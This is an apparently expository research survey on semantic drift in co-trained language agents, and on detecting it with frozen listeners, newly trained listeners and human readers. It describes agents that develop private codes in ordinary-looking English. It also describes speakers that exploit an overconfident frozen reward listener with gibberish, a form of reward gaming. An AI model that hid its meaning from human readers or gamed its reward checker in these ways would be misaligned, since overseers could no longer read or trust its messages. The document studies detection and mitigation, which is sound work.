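# Detecting Changed Word Meanings in Agent Messages with Frozen Listeners, Newly Trained Listeners and Human Readers

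## How co-trained agents can change what words mean and still succeed

Semantic drift is a change, during training, in what an agent's words convey relative to what people mean by them. It can happen when developers teach a neural network to write English and then train it further on a task, rewarding success but not wording. Two agents that learn together under such a reward can develop a private code made of ordinary English words, in sentences that may still look normal. Early experiments, from around 2019, used small translation and image-description networks. The concern now extends to large language models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports drifting language in the reasoning text of models rewarded only for a correct final answer.

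Researchers can look for changes in word meaning in three main ways. They can give the messages to a frozen listener, which learned from human language and whose weights then stayed fixed, train a new listener on the messages, or ask people to act on them. Each method replaces the partner the speaker trained with, and a small game shows why that partner must be replaced.

### The reference game

In a reference game, the speaker sees several items and must send a message that directs the listener to one of them, called the referent. The other items are called distractors. The listener sees the same items, reads the message and picks one. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of research on agents that learn to communicate, traces the game to David Lewis's 1969 work on convention.

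In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) play the game with three colour chips and one-word messages. If the referent is a greyish green and the distractors are a blue and a grey, the word "green" is enough to identify it. If the distractors are two other greens, "green" fits all three chips and a good speaker needs a narrower word. Human players in the same game switched to "sage". A listener that ignored the message and guessed would be right one time in three. Accuracy means little without this chance level, which is one divided by the number of candidates. An accuracy of 50% is well above chance with three chips but no better than chance with two.

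In the first stage of training, the speaker and the listener separately learn colour names from rounds that people played. In the second, they play each other, and both update their weights to raise the probability that the listener assigns to the right chip. A listener trained alongside the speaker in this way is called a co-trained listener. The second stage uses no human colour names, so any English the agents retain comes from the first stage.

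### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Language can go wrong in more than one way in the second stage. The usual division of these failures comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), in which Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman trained speakers to pick out one of two cartoon scenes.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. One of Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers, shown a camping scene, produced little beyond the word "camping" repeated. In semantic drift, the sentence may read well, but its words no longer fit the referent. Another speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the message is fluent and true, but the speaker and listener have come to read more into it than a person would. To isolate this case, the researchers restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the referent, which guaranteed good English and a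 true description. On one trial it chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, yet the co-trained listener picked correctly. The caption may have come to imply a yellow hat or a darker image, but a reader couldn't tell from its words.

The three kinds of drift require different evidence to detect. A language model can score structural drift from the text alone. Detecting semantic drift also requires the referent. Detecting pragmatic drift further requires the distractors and some knowledge of how a person would read the message alongside them, which is why Lazaridou and colleagues consider it the hardest to capture automatically. Semantic and pragmatic drift should also affect a human reader's accuracy differently. A false description can lead the reader to the wrong item and push accuracy below chance, whereas a true description that fits every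 candidate leaves the reader guessing, with accuracy at chance.

Many papers use "semantic drift" for both false descriptions and private readings of true ones. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, apply the term to any use of messages that is inconsistent with their natural-language meanings. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) applies it to any divergence from the source language when speaker and listener train jointly. A claim to have reduced "semantic drift" may therefore concern either problem or a mixture of the two.

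### Why the pair's own success rate cannot reveal drift

If a speaker and a listener that have learned a few colour words both swap "red" and "green", every round has the same outcome as before. The speaker now writes "green" for red chips, and the listener picks red chips when it reads "green".

For a given referent r, the probability that the pair succeeds is the sum, over all messages m, of the probability that the speaker sends m for r times the probability that the listener picks r on reading m. If both agents adopt any relabeling of the messages, the sum keeps the same terms in a different order, so their success rate does not change. Three words with distinct meanings therefore allow six equally successful codes, and ten words allow more than 3.6 million, but only one code in each set matches English.

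This shows that a scrambled code would do as well as English. It does not show that training would lead a pair there from an English start. Jacob and colleagues settle when it does in about the smallest game possible. The speaker sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener then presses a red or a blue button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square, and the reward depends on the shape and the button alone. (The buttons take the place of candidate items, so chance is 50%.)

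One number describes each agent:

- *S* is the probability that the speaker sends the message whose plain English meaning fits the shape, "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square.
- *L* is the probability that the listener does what the message literally tells it to do.

The pair succeeds when both follow English or when both reverse it, so

success = *SL* + (1 − *S*)(1 − *L*).

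Both agents climb this reward by gradient ascent, which means that each repeatedly shifts its number in the direction that raises success. With very small steps the process becomes a gradient flow, a pair of equations for how fast each number changes:

d*S*/d*t* = *L* − ½ and d*L*/d*t* = *S* − ½.

(Jacob and colleagues use half the success rate, which changes the speed but not the outcome.) The speaker moves towards English only while the listener is literal more than half the time, and vice versa. Adding the two equations shows that *S* + *L* − 1 grows exponentially and keeps its initial sign. Subtracting them shows that the difference between *S* and *L* shrinks exponentially. The two values therefore converge, and the starting sum determines where. If *S* + *L* starts above 1, both go to 1 and the pair ends up speaking English. If it starts below 1, both go to 0, so the speaker says "push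 blue" when shown the triangle and the listener responds to "push blue" by pressing red.

If the speaker starts at 0.3 and the listener at 0.6, the listener leans towards English, but the sum is only 0.9. Success begins at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 46%. The listener's number falls immediately because it is adapting to a speaker that mostly reverses the words. The speaker's number first rises towards English, reaching about 0.33 by the time the listener's has dropped to 0.5. Both then fall to 0, and success climbs to 100%. A second pair that starts at 0.45 and 0.6 has a sum of 1.05. Its success begins at 49% and also climbs to 100%, but in English. Nobody could tell from the two success curves alone which pair had kept its English.

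Other listeners can detect the changed meanings to some extent. The table compares the success rates that four listeners would each reach with the drifted speaker (*S* = 0) and with a perfect speaker of English (*S* = 1).

| Listener | With the drifted speaker | With a perfect English speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained partner of the drifted speaker (*L* = 0) | 100% | 0% |
| Starting listener, frozen before joint training (*L* = 0.6) | 40% | 60% |
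| Reader who takes the words literally (*L* = 1) | 0% | 100% |
| New listener, trained on the messages of the speaker in question | 100% | 100% |

The three tests produce scores of 40%, 0% and 100% for the same speaker, and all three are correct. The literal reader's 0% is far below chance, which means that the messages still carry information but that reading them literally leads to the wrong answer. The new listener's 100% confirms that the information is there. It would have reached 100% with the English speaker too, so in this game its final accuracy doesn't show whether the code is English.

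The frozen listener's 40% is the easiest of the three scores to misread. The same listener scored 46% with the same speaker before any joint training, so a complete reversal of the code lowered its score by only six points, which could pass for noise in a real experiment. The drop is small because this listener follows the literal meaning only 60% of the time, which keeps its score between 40% and 60% with any speaker in this game. A frozen listener that knew English perfectly would have shown the reversal as clearly as the literal reader did.

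This result comes from a simple model that gives each agent a single number and, as Jacob and colleagues point out, assumes that different messages trigger different behaviour. In this model, drift is impossible when both agents start above one half, meaning that both have decent English. The speaker in the worked example was poor from the outset. Real agents have thousands of words, and some of them probably start out badly learned even when the average is good, but the two-message game cannot establish that.

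Jacob and colleagues also use the game to derive a remedy. They add a second task with the rewards reversed (blue for the triangle, red for the square) and a second speaker for that task. Both speakers share one listener. If the speakers start identical, their effects on the listener cancel at first. A listener that starts above one half then moves each speaker towards the English message for its own task, and once the speakers differ, they move the listener the rest of the way to English. With starting values of 0.3 and 0.6, the drift disappears. One speaker's bad starting habits are no longer enough to produce a reversed code, because the other speaker's habits have the opposite effect on the listener. Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea with neural networks in a strategy game.

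### The effect in trained networks

The classic demonstration in trained networks is a translation game from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). One network translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. Each first learned its task from transcribed talks with human translations. Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on image captions. The first network's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and the second network kept learning as well. Correct English translations were used only for evaluation.

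BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference translation. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

Most of the German gain was available without changing the English. When Lee and colleagues held the first network fixed and let only the second adapt to the captions, German BLEU reached 22.37. Letting the English drift added roughly two more points, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 across three runs, and lowered the English score by almost fifteen. Agents can fall into a private code even when it gains them little, as long as the reward doesn't penalize leaving English.

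The fall in BLEU reflects different kinds of drift, and a good part of it is structural. One English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. It left out the man in the French sentence, yet the German translation correctly contained "mann". Other changes were clearly semantic. One trained model wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose reference contained "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have made the connection during joint training. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the German translation still uses "kind", the ordinary word for a child.

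An obvious fix is to reward fluency, so Lee and colleagues added a reward based on the probability that a separate language model assigned to each English message. English BLEU recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the language model's training text, and the messages became much more readable. But they still lost some meaning. For example, an old man in a black jacket became an old man in a jacket. Adding a reward for messages that let an image-retrieval model find the right picture raised English BLEU further with every language model, even though messages trained for fluency alone scored slightly better on fluency. With both rewards, Lee and colleagues saw no swaps like the "punk" one.

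A fluency score doesn't depend on which item a sentence refers to, so "push blue" scores the same whether "blue" means blue or red. Measuring overlap with a reference text gives an accurate paraphrase a lower score, but dropping one word barely changes the score, even if that word, such as the colour of a jacket, is all that distinguishes the intended item from a distractor.

Lee and colleagues' networks were tiny by current standards, but small networks are still useful for this kind of experiment because researchers can directly measure what each word has come to mean. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, return to the game with three colour chips. They plot the chips in a colour space that approximates human vision, average the coordinates of all the chips the speaker uses each colour word for, and measure how far that average is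 from the one for human speakers. Joint training raised the pair's success from 87% to 94%, while the mean distance from human usage rose from 10.31 to 39.69.

Part of that rise may come from vocabulary, since the speakers went from about 14 colour words to about 32, and the added words are presumably rarer and less well learned. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the rare words more often in the first stage of training, the distance after joint training fell to 27.11, still more than double the level before it. Training the speaker with 30 listeners in turn, without that repetition, raised the distance to 49.19. Across all nine combinations of listeners and repetition they tried, success stayed between 92% and 94% while the distance ranged from 27 to 49. The distance doesn't show whether a person who read "green" would pick the right chip either, because that depends on which other chips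 they could choose from.

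## Testing messages with a listener frozen before the agents train

Researchers can test whether a message still leads to the right item by giving it to a frozen listener. This listener took no part in the joint training, so it cannot have adjusted to changes in how the speaker uses words.

### The procedure and the drift score

1. Train a listener on descriptions that people wrote, then fix its weights.
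2. Choose a set of test items, each with a referent and distractors, that no agent has seen in training.
3. Before joint training begins, have the speaker write a message for every item, and record how often the frozen listener picks the referent.
4. Train the speaker with its partner. Keep the frozen listener out of this step, so that it neither supplies reward nor helps to decide which version of the speaker to keep.
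5. Have the trained speaker write new messages for the same items, and score them with the same frozen listener.

The drift score is the difference between the two results:

drift score = accuracy before − accuracy after.

If the frozen listener picks the referent 80% of the time before joint training and 65% after it, the drift score is 15 points. The 65% alone wouldn't show drift, because the speaker might have scored no higher before joint training. Hard items, a mediocre listener and a speaker with poor English all lower accuracy both before and after joint training, so they don't explain the drop. Changing the listener or the items between the two measurements would let differences in listener quality or item difficulty affect the score.

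The average can still hide drift, because joint training may improve a speaker in some ways while changing the meaning of some words. If 12% of the items go from right to wrong and 10% go from wrong to right, the drift score is only two points, even though the outcome changed for 22% of the items. Researchers who use the same items in each test can count the changes in each direction and look up which words were involved.

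The distractors also affect a frozen listener's results, because the listener has to choose between the target picture and a distractor. Lazaridou and colleagues instead measured semantic drift with a frozen captioning model, which gave the probability of each message given only the target picture. A true caption that doesn't distinguish the two pictures, such as "Mike has a hat", can therefore score well.

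*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a related check. Agents respond to the same events, a protocol certifies the terms on which their disagreement stays within a bound, and later tests check whether any terms have drifted. Restricting agents to certified terms reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models and by 72–96% in simulations. But the protocol compares agents with each other and not with human usage, so a word could pass if the agents had all changed its meaning in the same way.

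### How a weak listener hides drift

In the signalling game with two messages and two buttons, suppose that the frozen listener follows the literal meaning of a message with probability *q*. A speaker of perfect English then gets the right button with probability *q*. If the speaker swaps the two messages completely, the listener presses the right button only when it fails to follow the literal meaning, which has probability 1 − *q*. The drift score for the largest possible change is therefore

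*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

Accuracy falls by 80 points when *q* = 0.9, by 50 points when *q* = 0.75, and by 20 points when *q* = 0.6. A listener at *q* = 0.5 is guessing, so its accuracy doesn't change.

For a partial change, the drift score is 2*q* − 1 times the fall in *S*, the probability that the speaker uses the literally correct message. The frozen listener with *q* = 0.6 lost six points when its speaker's *S* fell from 0.3 to 0. Dividing those six points by 0.2 gives the true fall of 30 points. Researchers can estimate *q* by giving the listener messages from people, so in principle they can correct for a weak listener. However, the correction also multiplies the random error, here by five, so a better listener is still preferable.

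Listeners trained on real descriptions can be fairly weak. Achlioptas, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ShapeGlot*, had pairs of people play a reference game with three chairs. Human listeners found the right chair 97.2% of the time when the chairs differed clearly and 94.2% of the time when they were very similar. A neural listener trained on these games, and tested on new chairs and new speakers, reached 88.8% and 69.9%. (The human listeners could ask their partner questions, which gave them some advantage.)

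The same arithmetic works for three candidates if a swapped description points to one of the distractors and the listener's errors are split evenly between the other two chairs. A complete swap would lower the neural listener's accuracy by 83 points on the easy sets but only 55 on the hard ones. If the descriptions instead became vague enough to fit all three chairs, accuracy would fall to chance, a loss of 55 points on the easy sets and 37 on the hard ones. Similar distractors are useful because they force the speaker to be precise, but the listener must be able to tell the chairs apart.

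A listener can score highly without using words as people do, since it might rely on some other regularity in the data. To check this, Achlioptas and colleagues took descriptions that mentioned a single part of a chair, such as the legs, and removed either that part or a random other one from all three chairs. Accuracy dropped to 42.8% without the mentioned part and to 67.0% without another part, so the listener relied on what the words referred to. Hiding up to half of the words in a description had little effect on accuracy, provided the listener paid little attention to those words. A change of meaning confined to such words would probably go unnoticed.

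### Separating changed meaning from other causes

A frozen listener can do badly with a speaker whose words have kept their meanings. The listener may be poor in general, the items may be unlike anything in its training, or the speaker may use correct English that the listener never learned. A separate control tests each explanation.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
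|---|---|---|
| Poor listener | Messages written by people, on familiar items | The listener scores low on these too |
| New subject matter | Messages written by people, on familiar items and on the test items | The listener does well on the familiar items and worse on the test items |
| Unfamiliar but correct wording | The speaker's messages, read by people | People pick the referent where the listener fails |
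| Changed meaning | All of the above | The listener understands people's messages on the test items, but people misread the speaker's messages too |

Messages written by people are the most useful of these controls because they show how well the listener could have done on the test items with a speaker of ordinary English. The listener can do poorly even with such a speaker. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) deliberately assembled sets of four similar photographs on which a listener trained on captions would do poorly at first. People wrote the messages, so the listener's early errors could not have come from drift in a machine's language.

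New subject matter can lower a listener's accuracy by a few points even when the task stays the same. The chair listener scored 83.7% on familiar chairs described by new people, and 79.6% when the chairs were also new. New subject matter can also lower a speaker's score. Before any joint training, the French–English network of Lee and colleagues scored 34.05 BLEU on talks like those it had learned from, but only 27.18 on image captions. BLEU scores on different texts are only roughly comparable, but a drop like this should be counted in the baseline, not in the drift score.

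A poor listener and unfamiliar items are present both before and after joint training, so they mostly shrink the drift score and rarely create one. Unfamiliar wording is a bigger problem because it can appear during joint training. A speaker trained first on talks and then on photographs may learn a correct word for something in the photographs that the frozen listener was never trained on. The listener's accuracy then falls, just as it would if the speaker had given an old word a new meaning.

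Replacing the suspicious word doesn't show whether the speaker changed its meaning or the listener never learned it. If "child" works where "punk" failed, the speaker may have been using "punk" to mean a child. But "child" would also work better than "toddler" for a listener that had never learned "toddler", even though "toddler" is correct. A person has to read the message to tell the two cases apart, though the pattern of the listener's errors offers some evidence. A listener that doesn't know a word should more or less guess, whereas one that receives a word with a swapped meaning should repeatedly choose the same wrong kind of item.

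Human partners also create unfamiliar wording. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a patient who first describes a medicine bottle to a nurse in detail and after a week says only "back meds". Their listener updated its weights slightly after each round to keep up with such shortcuts, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. Such updating is useful in an assistant but would ruin a drift test, because the listener would learn the new meanings it was supposed to detect.

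### An image ranker as the frozen listener

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used a frozen listener in the French–English–German translation game. They gave each English message to an image ranker, a network pretrained to match captions with pictures, and measured how often it picked the right picture out of 20, where chance is 5%. Lee and colleagues had used a similar ranker as a source of reward, but Lu and colleagues used theirs only for measurement and chose which checkpoints to report by German BLEU, so it was a held-out listener.

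Their own method, seeded iterated learning, is meant to prevent drift by repeatedly copying the speaker. The copy, called the teacher, trains with the listener for 4,000 steps and then translates a set of French sentences. The original speaker, called the student, learns from these translations for 200 steps, and the listener then adjusts to the student for 300 steps. The next teacher is a copy of this student. Because the student imitates the teacher only briefly, it should pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language but not its oddities.

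The table gives averages over five runs, with the drift score calculated from the ranker's accuracy.

| Joint training | German BLEU | Ranker accuracy | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 15.68 | 21.9% | – |
| Task only | 27.11 | 9.7% | 12.2 |
| Task only, message length capped | 26.94 | 18.9% | 3.0 |
| Task plus practice on the original human translations | 27.35 | 23.7% | −1.8 |
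| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 21.7% | 0.2 |

The last row shows why a baseline is needed. Its accuracy of 21.7% is very low, but the speaker started at almost the same level. Training on the task alone, by contrast, removed nearly three quarters of the ranker's advantage over chance.

Much of the 12.2-point loss was probably structural drift rather than changed meaning. Capping message length cut the loss to three points and left the German translations almost as good. The uncapped messages often ended in a string of full stops or contained fragments such as "acacgame", which a network trained on captions probably couldn't handle. The three points still lost under the cap might include changed word meanings, but the ranker's accuracy can't separate those from clumsy English.

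The starting accuracy of 21.9% is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues do not report the ranker's accuracy on captions written by people. If the ranker would have found the right picture for 90% of those captions, it was sensitive and the speaker's English was poor from the start. If it would have found the right picture for only 25%, the ranker was weak, and a drift score of 0.2 is much weaker evidence that seeded iterated learning preserved meaning.

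They did run that control on the German side. The pretrained English–German network scored 20.12 BLEU on human captions and 15.68 on the pretrained speaker's English, so the speaker's own mistakes lowered the score by about 4.4 BLEU before any drift. Feeding the drifted English to a frozen copy of that network would have provided a second drift score, from a listener whose score on human captions was already known, but they do not report one.

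Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose the better of two English translations, but did not ask them to identify a picture from either one. When people could see the French sentence, they preferred seeded iterated learning to task-only training in 88% of comparisons, which agrees with the ranker. They preferred it to the starting speaker in 60%, a margin too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size (*p* = 0.21).

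A smaller experiment in the same paper clearly shows that word meanings can drift while the score rises. The speaker described objects with five properties, each with five possible values, in an invented code that had one word per value. Lu and colleagues counted the share of words that matched the code, which equals the accuracy of a listener that looks up every word in the original dictionary. The speaker had practised on only ten objects and started at about 65%. Task-only training raised this figure on new objects, so the drift score would have been negative. But the co-trained listener's accuracy rose further, so it was recovering some properties from the wrong words. For one value, a wrong word gradually replaced the right one, even as the speaker learned more of the code overall.

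The timing of the second measurement also matters. In the table, practice on human translations gave the best ranker accuracy. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer and found that the English of speakers trained this way reproducibly collapsed, suddenly, after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human translations more weight only delayed the collapse. The cause may have been the difference between the talks and the captions, because the two training objectives began to pull the speaker's weights in opposite directions just as the English collapsed. A drift score from an earlier checkpoint would have missed the collapse, so it is worth saving the speaker at regular intervals and scoring every version.

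### Swapping the speaker in MiniRTS

Co-adaptation changes listeners as well as speakers. To check whether a listener has drifted, researchers can reverse the test and pair the listener with a speaker it never trained with. Jacob and colleagues did this in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre.

The speaker, called the instructor, looks at the state of the game and issues an order such as "attack with dragon". The listener, called the executor, turns the order into actions for every unit. Both first learned to imitate people who had played these two roles in 5,392 games, and then trained together to win. The instructor could only choose from the 500 most common human instructions, which ruled out structural drift, so any private code had to use ordinary orders with changed meanings.

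After joint training, Jacob and colleagues replaced the instructor with the version that had only imitated people. An executor that still understood the orders as people do should play well with this instructor too. They tested one executor trained with a single instructor under the original rules and another trained with three instructors, each playing under different rules (multitask training). Each win rate comes from 2,000 games against scripted opponents.

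| Executor | With its own instructor | With the imitation-trained instructor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instructor | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 |
| Three instructors (multitask) | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 |
| One instructor, three times the training | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 |
| Three instructors, three times the training | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 |

Jacob and colleagues compare the executors in the third column and conclude that multitask training reduced drift, since 60.7% is well above 48.4%. But the multitask executor also scored higher with its own instructor. The losses from the swap, 17.3 and 15.8 points, differ by only 1.5 points, with a sampling error of about two, so the advantage of multitask training is doubtful on this measure. With three times the training, the losses differ by 4.3 points, more than twice the sampling error, and the advantage is clearer.

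The larger problem is that the win rate depends not only on comprehension but also on how well the executor handles its units and whether the instructor gives sensible orders. The imitation-trained instructor probably gave worse orders, since it had never trained to win. If so, even an executor that understood English perfectly would win less often with that instructor, and the lower win rate would look like drift.

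Other results from the same experiments suggest that the instructor's strategy strongly affects the win rate. Jacob and colleagues also tested the multitask executor under another set of rules, called variant D. It won 88.3% of its games with an instructor trained for those rules and 41% with an instructor trained for another variant. If the two instructors used words in much the same way, most of that 47-point gap came from the second instructor giving orders suited to the wrong game. With an instructor that gave random orders, the executor still won 33.2%. Researchers have to measure this floor because MiniRTS has no set of candidates from which to calculate a chance level.

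The imitation-trained pair, which had no chance to co-adapt, had a 30.3% win rate under the original rules. Replacing its executor with the one from joint training, while keeping its instructor, raised this to 48.4%. The new executor may have changed what some of the instructor's orders meant, but its tactics must have improved enough to outweigh any misunderstanding.

Jacob and colleagues do not report results for the jointly trained instructor paired with the imitation-trained executor. That pairing would complete the comparison and would be a frozen-listener test in the strict sense. Its win rate would still be an indirect measure, since a player can misread an order and win anyway. Jacob and colleagues also made a more direct check by counting how often an executor ordered to build a spearman built one.

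## How a speaker overfits to the listener that rewards it

The drift test keeps the frozen listener out of training. If that listener were used to reward the speaker, the speaker could adapt to it, and its messages might end up working with no other listener. A frozen listener is still an appealing source of reward because it can't learn a private code along with the speaker, and it costs far less than paying people to read messages.

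### Why freezing the listener is not enough

In the game with two messages and two buttons, freezing the listener completely solves the problem. The speaker's probability of using the literally correct message, *S*, changes at the rate *L* − ½. With the listener fixed at *L* = 0.6, the rate is always +0.1, so *S* climbs to 1 from any starting point. Even the speaker that started at 0.3, which developed a reversed code when the listener could learn, now ends up speaking English.

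The fix works because the speaker has only two messages to choose from and the listener interprets both correctly more often than not. Suppose the speaker can also send "zub", which never appeared in the listener's training. The listener still has to divide its probability between the two buttons, and it may happen to give red 99% after "zub" but only 60% after "push red". The speaker then gets more reward for sending "zub" than for sending "push red".

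The same can happen with any number of messages. Take a speaker that has one adjustable score for each message and referent, and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. For a referent *r*, gradient ascent changes the score of message *m* at the rate

*P*(*m* | *r*) × [*L*(*r* | *m*) − average success on *r*],

where *P*(*m* | *r*) is the probability that the speaker sends *m*, and *L*(*r* | *m*) is the probability that the listener picks *r* on reading it. A message's score rises whenever the message works better with this listener than the speaker's current messages do on average. What the message means to people appears nowhere in the formula. A clearer description and a lucky misreading earn the same reward, and a frozen listener never unlearns a misreading, so the speaker can exploit it for the rest of training.

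### The ShapeWorld experiment

Several groups, including Lazaridou and colleagues, have trained speakers against frozen listeners. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest measurement of what can go wrong. The experiments used ShapeWorld, a program that generates pictures of coloured shapes with captions such as "blue circle". Each game had one target picture and two distractors, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

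Wang and colleagues first trained the listeners on correct captions and froze them. Every listener reached at least 92% accuracy on new games. They then used one listener, the training listener, to reward the speaker, and kept others, the held-out listeners, out of the speaker's training. Speakers and listeners learned from separate sets of games.

The speaker could write up to ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one version it chose from the 15 tokens that ShapeWorld captions need, and in the other from the entire vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, about 51,000 tokens. The larger vocabulary raises the number of possible ten-token messages from about 577 billion to about 10<sup>47</sup>. The listeners with this vocabulary were still trained only on ShapeWorld captions, so nearly all of its tokens were absent from their training data.

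Wang and colleagues replaced the choice of each token with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax trick, which let them compute how a small change in the message would alter the listener's answer. They trained the speaker with this gradient instead of by trial and error. The table gives the speaker's accuracy on new games, averaged over ten runs.

| Vocabulary | With the training listener | With held-out listeners | Tokens that belong to ShapeWorld |
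|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker did very well with its training listener but hardly better than chance with any other. Testing on new pictures, the usual check for overfitting, didn't reveal the problem because the private code worked on them too. Judged only by results with the training listener, the larger vocabulary even looks four points better.

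This drift would be easy to catch without a second listener, since only one token in a hundred related to shapes or colours. The small-vocabulary speaker's ten-point loss is harder to detect that way because all its tokens were ordinary ShapeWorld words. The held-out listeners scored at least 92% on correct captions, so some of the speaker's success must have depended on combinations of those words that the training listener interpreted differently.

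### Overconfidence, and why ensembles help

Wang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the listener's overconfidence. The listener in this game can't decline to answer, so its best response to an unfamiliar message is to give each picture a third of its probability. A well-calibrated listener, whose confidence matches its accuracy, would do this, and the speaker would gain nothing by sending the message. An overconfident listener favors one picture anyway, and the speaker can earn rewards by exploiting that accidental preference.

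To test this explanation, they measured the entropy of the listeners' answers, which is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over the three pictures. Entropy is 0 when the listener is certain and 1.58 bits when it gives every picture the same probability. A listener that gives one picture 98% and the others 1% each has an entropy of only 0.16 bits. An ideal listener would have low entropy on correct captions and high entropy on gibberish. The single listener had very low entropy on both.

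The gibberish in this test came from a speaker trained against a single listener. Training selected those messages because they made a listener confident, so they weren't a random sample of unfamiliar text. The result shows that a speaker can find strings that a listener confidently misreads, which is enough for the argument, but it doesn't show how common those strings are.

The remedy that worked was an ensemble, in which Wang and colleagues averaged the answers of several listeners to compute the reward. Each listener started from different random weights and learned from different games, so the listeners agree about "red circle", which they all learned, but have no reason to agree about a string that none of them has seen. If one of 30 listeners gives the referent 98% for such a string, and the other 29 give it a third on average, the speaker's reward is only 35.5%. To get a higher reward,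 the speaker has to find messages that lead most listeners to the referent, and correct descriptions are the obvious candidates.

They also tried dropout, a substitute that needs less compute. It switches off a random part of a single network each time the network reads a message, so averaging many passes roughly imitates a group of slightly different listeners. The dropout listener was still confident about gibberish, and speakers trained with it still failed with held-out listeners, no matter how many passes were averaged. Raising the dropout rate from 10% to 20% or 30% made no difference. This is probably because all the passes share one set of weights. Switching off a tenth of the network makes an accidental reading slightly less certain but seldom changes which picture the listener picks.

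With ensembles of 10, 20 and 30 listeners, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed as the ensemble grew. That is a real success, but it doesn't mean that the speakers wrote English. With 30 listeners, 48.4% of the tokens belonged to ShapeWorld, far more than 1%, but about half the tokens were still outside the domain. No people read the messages, but Wang and colleagues compared the speakers' words with the correct captions using word vectors, which place related words close together. When they added up all the words in a message, the ensemble's speaker was clearly nearer to the captions than the single listener's speaker (a distance of 10.37 against 13.03). When they compared only the first word, to remove the effect of repetition, the distances were nearly equal (8.52 against 8.72).

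An ensemble can only correct errors on which its members disagree. The same limit appears in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined ensembles whose members were pretrained separately and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds failed to prevent several of the exploits that the study analysed. Sharing weights seems to reduce the protection further. The overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison of two efficient designs, in which giving each member its own small set of additional weights throughout the network protected better than varying only the final layer. Dropout is the extreme case, because its members share all their weights.

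A group of listeners also stops being a safeguard once its members can learn from the speaker. In the colour-chip game of Zhang and colleagues, where every listener kept updating its weights, the speaker with 30 listeners moved further from human colour naming than the speaker with one. The positions of its colour categories matched human ones less well, even though the score for how compactly each word covers its region of colour space rose from 0.24 to 0.31, close to the human value of 0.32.

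The result probably differs from that of Wang and colleagues' ensemble because of when the speaker met its listeners. Wang and colleagues' speaker had to satisfy all 30 frozen listeners with the same message, whereas Zhang and colleagues' speaker met its listeners one after another, so each newcomer could adjust to the code the speaker already had. The number of listeners made little difference to the distance when the speaker had practised rare words heavily beforehand.

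### Training a speaker to suit one listener and not another

A speaker can adapt to a particular listener without writing gibberish or making false statements. Singh, Ding and colleagues (2022) made this their goal in *Know your audience*. They borrowed a rule from the board game Dixit, in which a player scores when some of the others understand a clue but not all of them. Their speaker captioned a picture for two frozen listeners, each of which had to pick out the picture from among three random distractors. They rewarded the speaker with the first listener's accuracy minus the second's, a method they call listener subtraction.

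Both listeners were copies of one pretrained model with the same weights, but the second saw altered pictures. In one experiment, every picture contained two items of clothing, and the second listener saw only the one at the top right. The speaker learned to mention the item that this listener couldn't see. The share of captions that correctly named the bottom-left item rose from 29% to 60%, while the share for the top-right item fell from 31% to 14%. The second listener's accuracy dropped to chance (25%), while the first listener's stayed about the same. Speakers trained with the first listener alone named the two items equally often, each in about 47% of captions.

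In another experiment, the second listener saw ordinary photographs in black and white. The share of the speaker's captions that used colour words rose from 3% to 99%, with captions like "person in front of a bicycle" replaced by ones like "red and white". The first listener's lead over the second grew from almost nothing to 16 points, but both did far worse than at the start because colour alone is a poor way to identify a photograph. The reward depended only on the difference between their scores, so the speaker was not penalised for becoming less informative to both.

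To limit drift, Singh and colleagues trained less than 0.1% of the speaker's parameters, because training more of them led to more drift. They also based the reward on the listener's choice between pictures. When they instead rewarded the difference in how well the caption matched the target picture, the speaker in the black-and-white experiments tended to name the same colour for every picture. This raised the reward but wouldn't help a listener tell the pictures apart. They checked the captions with word counts and a language model but didn't test them on people.

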